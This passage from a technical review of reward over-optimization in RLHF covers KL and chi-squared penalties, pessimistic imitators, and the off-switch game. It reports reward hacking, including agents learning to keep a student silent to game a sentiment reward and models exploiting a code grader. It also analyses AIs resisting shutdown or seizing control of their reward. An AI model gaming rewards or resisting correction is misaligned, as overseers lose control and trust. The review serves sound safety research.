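The ensemble did worse than ordinary training on every summarization test and better on both instruction tests. On Pythia 1B, larger reward models didn't fix the ensemble's poor results.

On Pythia 1B with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.01, ordinary training reached its best gold score at about 100 nats and then declined. Training with sign robustness ended with a higher score than that peak, so the method did more than stop training early. It still needed a large enough KL penalty, since the gold score collapsed at β = 0.001 with or without sign robustness.

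The large gain in the first row is somewhat suspect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has several of the same authors, reports a win rate of 62.2% for GRPO with a KL penalty on Pythia 1B, starting from a similar 17.8%. It uses the same summarization task and gold model. The experiments may differ in other ways, but the ordinary penalty reaches 62% in one paper and 21% in the other, so its performance must depend heavily on how researchers set up the training. The results on the larger models, where the baseline is strong, suggest a more modest benefit.

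This method also tends to miss large overestimates by the reward model. A greatly overrated response will score far above the group's average, and it may take a large change to the final layer to bring its score below that average. The method would then treat the score as reliable.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply pessimism to best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy's weights and has no KL penalty. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. This network makes larger errors on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract a multiple of its error from each response's score before choosing the best one.

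They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The second network was trained only on responses to GSM8K training problems. Each cell below gives the accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512, where the divergence is about 5.2 nats.

| Test | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
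| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

With the reward model alone, drawing more responses eventually reduced accuracy, almost to zero on BigBench-Hard. Pessimism prevented most of this loss. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best.

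This is closer to a reference policy than it seems, because the second network learns from the policy's own samples and so measures how typical a response is. The important difference is that it uses the reward model's features instead of the response's probability. The choice of features matters a great deal, as a version that used a random network's features did much worse.

In one case from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a wordy answer to a laundry problem near the top of 1,000 responses, even though the answer got the arithmetic wrong and left out the required answer format. With pessimism, it fell to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the missing format was probably what lowered its rank. If so, a wrong answer in the right format might still have ranked high.

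### Better scores and flatter solutions

A Bayesian reward model comes closer to a formal value learner's posterior. An ordinary reward model scores a response by multiplying its features by fixed weights. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) use probability distributions for both the features and the weights. They also keep both non-negative and push most of them towards zero, so each score depends on only a few features.

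With 40,000 training comparisons and a small Gemma model, the scores' accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 68.8% to 74.2%. On a test where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

The benefit to trained policies is harder to judge. Duan and colleagues used their reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO and tested the result on eight benchmarks. Their individual results give an average of 67.5 before training and 75.0 after it, compared with 68.6 for the best competing method. But nearly all of the gain came from two benchmarks, including a rise from 32.6 to 72.0 on trivia questions. The average of the other six rose from 73.5 to 74.1. For a second Llama model, the average went from 62.1 to 62.3, while the best competitor reached 63.9. (The paper prints lower averages for the starting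 models than these results give.)

The uncertainty in this reward model also has a limited effect on training the policy. As Duan and colleagues describe it, each response still gets one score, with no deduction for uncertainty. That is reasonable for an agent that maximizes expected reward, because it needs only the posterior mean. Any improvement then comes from a better mean, and the experiment doesn't show whether the new reward model could replace the KL penalty.

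Gradient regularization replaces the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, without estimating uncertainty. It penalizes the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected learned reward changes as training adjusts the policy's parameters. This steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward. If similar responses have similar true quality, a narrow peak is likely to be an error in the reward model.

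*Gradient Regularization* tests this on instruction following. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences used for training and also judged the final responses. The table gives win rates against reference responses for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
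| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

These figures are also evidence that a KL penalty does more than stop training early. All of the reinforcement-learning runs already used early stopping, and the penalty still improved every model.

The difference was larger when a weak language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters started with an accuracy of 37.5%. Its accuracy fell to 1.9% without regularization, but rose to 55.5% with the KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularization. Unregularized models learned to produce extra brackets and made-up tags that confused the judge.

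The outcome also depends on the course of training. In theory, repeatedly resetting the reference to the current policy leads to the same optimum as a smaller β. But on the summarization task, resets did better than every fixed β tried, and raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. *Gradient Regularization* attributes this to the flatter solutions that training finds between resets. Resets did not improve the strongest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B.

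Flatness does not help when the reward model is wrong over a wide region. For example, if labelers consistently prefer flattering answers, many similar answers will have inflated scores, and there may be no narrow peak to avoid.

### When extreme scores are too common

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail at any value of β when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly, as t grows, than any exponential function of −t.

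The proof constructs a policy that usually copies the reference. With a small probability p, it instead gives one of the reference policy's responses with a learned reward above t. Its divergence is at most

p × ln( 1 / P(reward above t) )

where P is the probability under the reference policy. The gain in expected learned reward is roughly p times t or more. So we can hold the gain fixed by reducing p in proportion as t grows. The divergence then depends on the ratio of ln(1/P) to t, and with a heavy tail this ratio can be made as small as we like.

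Suppose the learned reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, for every t above 1. A policy that gives a response with a reward above 1,000 one time in a hundred raises the expected learned reward by about 15 points, with a divergence of at most 0.21 nats. A policy that gives a response with a reward above a million one time in 100,000 raises it by the same amount, with a divergence of at most 0.0004 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a probability of e^−t, the divergence needed for this gain would not shrink as t increased. If the distribution were normal, it would grow.

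Meanwhile the policy's true reward barely changes, because the policy almost always copies the reference. This assumes that no response is good or bad enough to matter even at a tiny probability. A larger β doesn't help, because β multiplies a divergence that can be as close to zero as we like. The sum Z in the formula for π* is infinite at every β, so there is no best policy.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of the true reward, then under certain conditions the best policy's true reward rises without limit as the penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues considered a similar case, in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent normal noise. If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, the gold score rises by 0.8 points for each extra point of proxy score, so it never falls as the proxy score increases.

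But it did fall in their experiments, so real errors must break at least one of these assumptions. A light tail alone doesn't make the penalty safe. In the example with three answers, the scores lie between 1 and 5, and the policy at β = 0.5 still does far worse than the reference.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether open-source reward models have heavy tails by searching for extreme scores with an adapted method for searching through token sequences. The results were consistent with light tails, but the researchers caution that heavy tails are common elsewhere and that future rewards may have them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that, with the usual training method, the error in a learned reward can grow without bound even when the reward model fits its comparisons perfectly.

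The theorem proves that bad policies exist close to the reference, but ordinary training might never reach them. A policy learns from the responses it samples, so training is unlikely to find a response with a probability of 10^−20, however high its score. The theorem would be more relevant if the search were stronger or the extreme responses were easier to find.

### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

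The KL penalty fails in the heavy-tailed case because it charges for the logarithm of how much more common a response has become. A chi-squared penalty charges for the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y) × ( π(y) / π0(y) ) − 1

The earlier policy that raises one response's probability from 10^−20 to 1 in 1,000 has a KL divergence of only about 0.04 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of about 10^14. The two penalties are much closer when the response was already common. If its probability rises from 50% to 60%, the KL divergence is 0.02 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 0.04.

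Charging for the ratio gives a guarantee that the KL penalty lacks. For any quantity that depends on the response, the change in its average between π0 and π is at most

√( χ²(π ‖ π0) × its variance under π0 )

This bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. If the quantity is the reward model's error, and the reward model is accurate on the reference policy's responses, then its average error on the new policy's responses stays small as long as the chi-squared divergence is small. In the heavy-tailed example, the variance is 0.75, so a gain of 15 points requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300, whichever responses the policy uses. The bound requires a finite variance, and this penalty would fail too if the tail were heavy enough to make the variance infinite.

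In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) add a chi-squared term to the KL penalty for training on a fixed set of comparisons. They describe this as a way to build in pessimism, and prove that it limits over-optimization. The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the good policy one hopes to match, not every policy that training might consider. Implementing it requires changing one line of code in a standard method.

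In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan start from the correlation between learned and true reward among the reference policy's responses. If the correlation is c, and we measure both rewards in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ ( learned gain − √( (1 − c²) × χ² ) ) / c

For instance, with a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a gain of 0.8 in learned reward guarantees a gain of at least 0.25 in true reward. For tasks with many steps, they apply the penalty to how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. They report that this penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty in four test settings, including training from human feedback.

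The chi-squared penalty also changes how the policy responds to an inflated score. The factor that multiplies a response's probability rises linearly with its reward, whereas under the KL penalty it rises exponentially. Responses with low enough rewards get zero probability. In the three-answer example, a chi-squared coefficient of 0.066 gives C 25% of the time and B 75%, the same mix as the quantilizer. If the reward model scores C at 10 instead of 5, the chi-squared policy raises C to 62%, compared with 98% under the KL penalty.

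Stronger protection against a faulty reward also brings a stronger bias against everything the reference policy rarely does. Yu and colleagues discuss a 2025 method that applies a chi-squared penalty to best-of-n sampling. Its accuracy doesn't fall as n grows, but it has difficulty outperforming ordinary best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n. They think the method is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

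## When the reference policy is only an imitation of people

The limits described so far use low probability under the reference policy as a sign of danger. If the reference policy almost never does something harmful, a policy that stays near it will rarely do it either. But a language model's reference policy is a network trained to imitate human writing, and it gives some probability to things no person would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an optimizer can make these imitation errors its main behaviour while staying close to the reference policy.

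### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Suppose a clerk never deletes customer records, and an imitator trained on the clerk's work gives deletion a probability of 1%. The imitator is good by the usual standard. Training raises the probability of what the clerk does, which makes KL(clerk ‖ imitator) small, and here that divergence is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A policy that also deletes records 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator, but its divergence from the clerk, KL(policy ‖ clerk), is infinite because the clerk's probability of deletion is zero.

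Cohen and colleagues' counterexample has the same form. There are two outcomes, and the trusted person never produces the second. The imitator and the trained policy both give the second outcome a probability of ε/2, where 0 < ε ≤ 1. The person and the policy are then both within ε nats of the imitator, but the policy is infinitely far from the person, however small ε is.

A KL penalty toward an imitator can permit things people never do, because of the direction of the divergence used in training the imitator. Training penalizes the imitator heavily for missing something people do, but only slightly for giving some probability to something they never do. The KL penalty then compares the policy with the imitator rather than with people, so it can be small even for behavior no person would show. For example, if the imitator gives a 1% probability to deleting records, the policy could delete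 them every time with a penalty of only 4.6 nats.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that advanced imitators of humans would threaten human extinction. An imitator that only acts on its predictions makes a one-in-a-billion mistake about once in a billion actions. The danger in the 2024 paper comes from adding an optimizer, which can favor the mistake if it earns more reward.

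### What an imitator cannot rule out

To see whether a better imitator would solve the problem, Cohen and colleagues examine an ideal one. It uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that predicts with every possible computer program, treating each as a hypothesis about how the person behaves. A program of n bits has a prior probability of 2^−n, so simple hypotheses start out more likely, and Bayes' rule updates these probabilities as the person acts. The imitator averages all the programs' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

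Suppose this imitator has watched the clerk until the end of 2029. One program describes the clerk correctly. Another is identical except for an added instruction that, from 2030 onwards, makes it do whatever earns the most reward. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so observing the clerk hasn't changed their relative weights, which depend only on the length of the added instruction. If the instruction takes 30 bits, the second program has 2^−30 times the weight of the first, or about one billionth.

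Every other program has a similar twin, so when 2030 arrives, the imitator assigns a total weight of at least 2^−30 to the hypothesis that the clerk will now maximize reward. A policy that maximizes reward from then on has a divergence from the imitator of at most 30 × ln 2, or about 21 nats, over all its remaining actions.

The theorem generalizes this argument. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. When a simple event happens for the first time, then for any target below the highest achievable expected reward, some policy π exceeds the target and satisfies

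KL(π ‖ π0) ≤ ln 2 × ( K(event) + K(reward) + K(target) + c )

where π0 is the imitator. The constant c covers the code for searching through plans, applying Bayes' rule and checking a few conditions. It doesn't depend on the event or on how long the agent will act. K(reward) is small if the agent observes its reward as a number, because the goal is then just to add the numbers up. The K(target) term strictly measures the target times the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, and one can choose a target that makes this product simple. (The paper prints a looser bound, which divides by ln 2, but its proof gives this one.)

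The theorem alone doesn't show that the new policy is harmful. To show that, Cohen and colleagues also assume that an agent in the real world could permanently secure nearly maximal reward only by unsafe means, such as taking control of its own reward.

Thirty bits is probably too few for code that can plan. With 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 nats, about 87 times the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in a single response. A penalty that large would deter a chatbot, which would incur it again in every conversation, but an agent with one long life incurs it once and collects the extra reward at every step. At β = 0.1, the penalty for 693 nats is 69 points of reward, so a gain of 0.1 points per step would offset it after about 700 steps. The agent can also wait for a suitable event, because copying the imitator in the meantime incurs no penalty.

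More training data barely helps, because the amount of data does not appear in the bound. The imitator learns more about the clerk from the extra data, but so do the twin programs. Data can help only by using up the simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events as trivial as reaching a particular time step. There is always a round number ahead, such as step 10^9 or step 10^12, that a program can specify in very few bits.

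Data helps a great deal in more restricted settings. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) studies problems with finitely many situations or a simple linear structure. It proves that the divergence between an imitator and an expert is then roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so ten times as many demonstrations cut it to about a tenth. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often a deployed agent meets something unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

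Changing the measure of distance can make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the person. A KL limit at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference policy. The chi-squared penalty for the 30-bit switch would be up to about a billion, but it would be just as large for a useful discovery that was equally unlikely under the imitator.

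### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues also looked for this effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference policy, so it served as both the imitator and the environment.

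The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty for divergence. If the penalty was small, the agent ignored it once it had found a high-reward strategy, and if it was large, the agent never learned much. They therefore built a policy whose total divergence could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per episode. They ran three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

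The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and silent turns use so few tokens that many fit into an episode. Ten empty replies score 5 points, more than the maximum of 4 for four delighted replies. The agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small for them to change the spacing or force the student to stay silent, but they used most of it moving toward the same behavior.

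Most of the divergence came in the first few silent turns. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral predicts more of them, so staying silent adds almost no divergence. When the researchers doubled the episode length without raising the total divergence budget, the agents had half as much divergence available per token. But silence remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that engineers should monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token.

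GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Which teacher is better | Which is more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent and base model | Base model, 88.7% to 11.3% | Base model, 96.0% to 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent and base model | Base model, 84.7% to 15.3% | Base model, 71.0% to 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% to 17.7% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% to 14.3% |

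A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn any pattern that Mixtral produces once in 22,000 episodes into the agent's only behaviour. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who remarks, "I didn't want to bother you". They infer that the agent is further from real people than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Mixtral also imitates documents rather than teachers, and some documents may contain broken transcripts or empty templates, so silence could be a reasonable prediction of text even though it is terrible teaching.

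The experiment supports one part of the theory, that an optimizer can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show, with only a small penalty. This may help explain the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured. The theorem also requires that good strategies for earning reward be simple because they maximize reward. The experiment does not verify this, since silence is simple for other reasons. It also used only one base model, so only the proof supports the claim about training data. The teacher in the experiment became rude, but the experiment did not produce a catastrophic outcome.

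In forum replies to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with small changes that fool a classifier. As an idea to test, the reader suggested a penalty that works at several scales, so that text has to look normal both token by token and in a summary of the whole. Each new silence is predictable from the ones before it, but a summary of the lesson would look very odd.

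### An imitator that asks for help

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses, so an action keeps some probability if any one of them gives it some. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that instead gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. Suppose three models of the clerk remain, with posterior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Model | Keep the record | Archive it | Delete it | Ask for help |
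|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (60%) | 70% | 25% | 5% | |
| Second (30%) | 60% | 38% | 2% | |
| Third (10%) | 80% | 20% | 0% | |
| Ordinary average | 68% | 28.4% | 3.6% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The lowest probabilities sum to only 80%, so in the remaining 20% of cases the imitator asks a person what to do. A policy that always deletes the record has a KL divergence of 3.3 nats from the ordinary average, but an infinite divergence from the pessimistic imitator, which gives deletion zero probability.

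A model counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least some threshold times the combined probability of that model and all more likely models. All three models count at a threshold of 0.05. At 0.2, the third is excluded, the probability of deletion becomes 2%, and always deleting has a KL divergence of 3.9 nats. If the third model is the true one, excluding it removes the protection.

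If the true model is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so keeping the policy within 10 nats of the imitator also keeps it within 10 nats of the person. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if the threshold is less than δ times that model's prior probability. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which introduced this imitator, recommends a threshold a few orders of magnitude below that prior probability. The designers have to estimate the prior probability because they don't know the true model.

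This brings back explicit uncertainty, but about what the person would do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cautious robot took a minimum over reward functions, whereas this method takes a minimum over models of behaviour and uses a single learned reward function. This helps when every labeler mistakes nonsense for a good answer. A posterior over rewards can then concentrate on the wrong reward, but the pessimistic imitator would still block an action that the demonstrator never takes, however highly the reward model scored it.

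The drawback is that someone has to answer the questions. When the imitator acts alone, the sum over all time of its cubed probability of asking is finite, so it must ask less and less often. But a probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies this condition and still produces about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. An optimizer that steers toward unusual situations might need help more often than the imitator would.

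*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for an agent that asks a mentor for help and applies the answers to similar situations. Under standard assumptions, the number of questions it asks and its total loss of reward both grow more slowly than time, even where some mistakes are permanent.

### From theory to a working system

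The most obvious objection to the theorem is that it concerns a predictor nobody can run. Cohen and colleagues answer that Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry anyone who builds increasingly careful predictors. That is a reason for concern, but it isn't evidence that trained networks share the flaw, because a network might generalize in a way that gives almost no weight to hypotheses like "the clerk until 2030". The silent teacher, however, is modest evidence that real models do leave simple behaviours open.

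Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build the pessimistic imitator they proposed as a remedy, so they could not test it. An ensemble of models might approximate the set of plausible hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. Models trained on similar data could all leave out the same possibility.

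*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related algorithm that can be run. It takes several models, assumes that some number s of them are safe, and draws a response from one chosen at random. To get the probability of accepting that response, it averages the s lowest probabilities that the models give the response and divides by the average over all the models. After R rejections it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, whichever models those are and however "unsafe" is defined. With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm produces each response with the lowest probability that any model gives it. Applied to the three models of the clerk, it would give the last row of the table.

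Kalai and colleagues tested the method on artificial distributions and image generation, and used it to produce outputs directly, not as a reference policy. They warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Long responses make this worse for any method that relies on agreement. If a pessimistic imitator leaves 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, its chance of completing a 500-token answer without asking for help is below 1%.

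In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) apply the pessimism to the reward instead. Their agent observes rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. Because the agent uses Solomonoff induction, it is reluctant to dismiss simple hypotheses. The same reluctance that made the Bayesian imitator unsafe makes this agent cautious, because when something simple happens for the first time, it can't rule out that −L will follow forever. If that hypothesis has a probability of 2^−20, an L of about 2 million is enough to trigger the handover.

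Ebtekar and Cohen prove that with a large enough L, the optimizing part of the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor has caused it. The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor. The number of safety handovers is finite, but its bound grows in proportion to L. They report no experiments, and their agent isn't computable. It blocks harmless novelty, and it might build a successor without the restriction. They cite *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) as a sign that engineers can train pessimism into networks. In that paper, policies trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one.

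### The cost of never surprising anyone

A policy that avoids everything its demonstrators might never do will also avoid some excellent ideas. One forum reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if an agent can use past rewards to predict what will be rewarded in a new situation, it can probably use past behaviour to predict what is normal there too. A third disagreed, because a person can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps towards it.

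The third reader seems right, at least where people can check the result. Cohen and colleagues accept such a limit and claim only a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an earlier paper on pessimistic agents, argues informally that we should expect these agents to modestly outperform a human mentor, but does not prove it.

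The ordinary penalty already shows a similar trade-off. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a grader it could exploit. Without a penalty, the model exploited the grader 49.8% of the time under a programmer prompt. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but largely by preventing learning, since accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's under every prompt.

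### Bad behaviour that the reference policy already shows

Even a perfect pessimistic imitator excludes only what its demonstrators never do. Cohen and colleagues assume we can trust the demonstrator to avoid the particular outcomes that matter. But people who write on the web lie, insult one another and publish insecure code, so a faithful imitation of them will do these things too.

The KL penalty doesn't remove such behaviour. The formula for the best penalized policy, which *GARDO* (2025) also applies to image generators, implies that outputs with equal rewards keep the same relative odds as in the reference policy. Suppose 20% of the reference policy's programs contain a security hole that the reward model can't detect. If they score the same as secure programs, their share stays at 20% for every value of β. If they score one point higher, perhaps because they are shorter, their share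 rises to 40% at β = 1. A policy that writes only insecure programs could have a KL divergence from the reference policy of as little as 1.6 nats.

Larger values of β can bring the share of insecure programs back towards 20% but never below it. Removing these programs requires a reward that detects them, and the penalty then discourages removing them. The KL divergence needed to remove a fault is only 0.2 nats if it appears in 20% of programs, but 4.6 nats if it appears in 99%.

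The same problem applies to plans. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum post, asks whether closeness to familiar behaviour explains why language models rarely find the bizarre solutions that game-playing systems often found. A reply argued that the KL penalty mostly works sentence by sentence, so it prevents gibberish but still allows long, fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating. This is only an intuition, but it fits the silent teacher example, where a few unlikely steps made everything after them likely.

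Engineers could train the policy to imitate only people whose conduct they trust. But a smaller group provides fewer examples, so more models of its behaviour remain plausible, and a pessimistic imitator would have to ask for help more often.

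## Asking questions and deferring to people

The pessimistic imitator asks for help when its models of a person predict different actions. A formal value learner asks because the answer may change which action has the highest expected reward, as it could in the folder example. It has the same reason to let a person stop it, since a veto is also evidence of what the person wants.

### The off-switch game

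*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which may mean disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

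Suppose U is equally likely to be +10 or −10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. If the robot waits and the person never errs, a good action goes ahead and a bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot is trying to maximize the person's reward, so it doesn't disable the off switch.

Waiting has this value only because the person's decision depends on U. If the robot were switched off at random, waiting could never beat the better of acting at once and switching itself off.

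The gain shrinks as the robot grows surer or the person errs more. Let p be the probability that the action is good, with p at least one half, and let e be the probability that the person makes the wrong choice. Acting at once earns 10(2p − 1) on average and waiting earns 10(p − e), so the gain from waiting is

10 × (1 − p − e)

When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, the robot waits only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

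| Probability that the action is good | Person never errs | Errs 5% of the time | Errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 99% | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |

Under Boltzmann choice, the person errs 27% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 5% at λ = 0.3. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for the person, and does worse by waiting if the person ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

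They also derive the gain when the robot's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If h(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, then

gain from waiting = σ² × E[h′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's approval depends strongly on U. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overrode its best guess at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

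Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot performed best when its variance matched that of the true posterior, and extra uncertainty hurt performance more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The person may also know less than the robot. Someone who can't see that an assistant has already backed up a file might stop it from deleting the original. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases where each side sees only part of the situation, and finds that a rational robot always defers to a better-informed person and never to a less-informed one. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee obedience in an assistance game. Two of them are that the robot knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

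### When the agent stops deferring

In the table, a robot that is 90% sure its action is good does better by overruling a person who errs 20% of the time. It earns 8 by acting and 7 by waiting, so the person benefits from its disobedience. But if the action really has only a 50% chance of being good, acting earns 0 and waiting earns 3. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether the way these agents treat human instructions is a feature or a bug. Judging by these numbers, the answer depends on whether the robot's confidence is justified.

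*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a coding error makes a robot disregard a person's instructions. In this game, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal odds, and a safe action is worth 1. The robot doesn't know which value is right, and in one case in ten its code contains a sign error that turns −50 into +54. A robot with the error believes that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever the person wants. No instruction can change this belief, and the robot attributes an order to shut down to human error. The error leads to the loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. The other games can't offset this because no outcome is worth more than 2.

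Programming the robot to obey every shutdown order raises the value of the game to 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the place where the button works, it does, and the loss returns. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot switch itself off. A reward that exactly replaces what the robot would lose by shutting down works only if avoiding the button has some disadvantage for the robot. Carey concludes that obedience should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified, instead of an entire prior.

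Deference could also fail after an agent has learned too much. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, describes an AI with three candidate reward functions. It starts pursuing the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and infers that one of the other two must be right. Suppose a compromise between those two is worth 4 under either of them, while people working without the AI would achieve 6. The AI then prefers shutdown to pursuing the compromise. But it could also avoid shutdown, watch people until it knows which reward is right, and then maximize that one. If this is worth 10, the AI will resist being switched off.

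Preventing the AI from learning the reward doesn't make it keep deferring to people. It had a reason to defer only because it expected people's behaviour to reflect the correct reward, which means it could learn the reward from that behaviour. If it can't resolve its remaining uncertainty, it acts on the posterior mean of the reward.

Defenders of assistance games reply that resistance is harmful only if the AI ends up with the wrong reward. If its prior includes the true reward and it learns correctly, it refuses to shut down only when shutting down would leave people worse off by their own standards, so the fault lies in the prior. This is correct, but it gives up much of the appeal of deference, because people want an off switch partly in case the prior is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe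 with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so it has a reason to ask people about that but no reason to ask whether they want paperclips.

A more practical reply is that an agent may still have much to learn for a long time, and its designers could use that time to improve the prior. Others try to separate obedience from the rest of the reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models an assistance game in which people send a shutdown instruction along with their preferences about actions. It requires that neither kind of preference depend on the other.

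### Why a fixed reward gives no reason to ask

Whatever its weaknesses, the theory gives an agent a reason to ask and to wait. The penalized objective does not. Suppose an agent can receive a message m before it acts. The expected value of its best choice is then

E[ max over a of E[R(a) | m] ]

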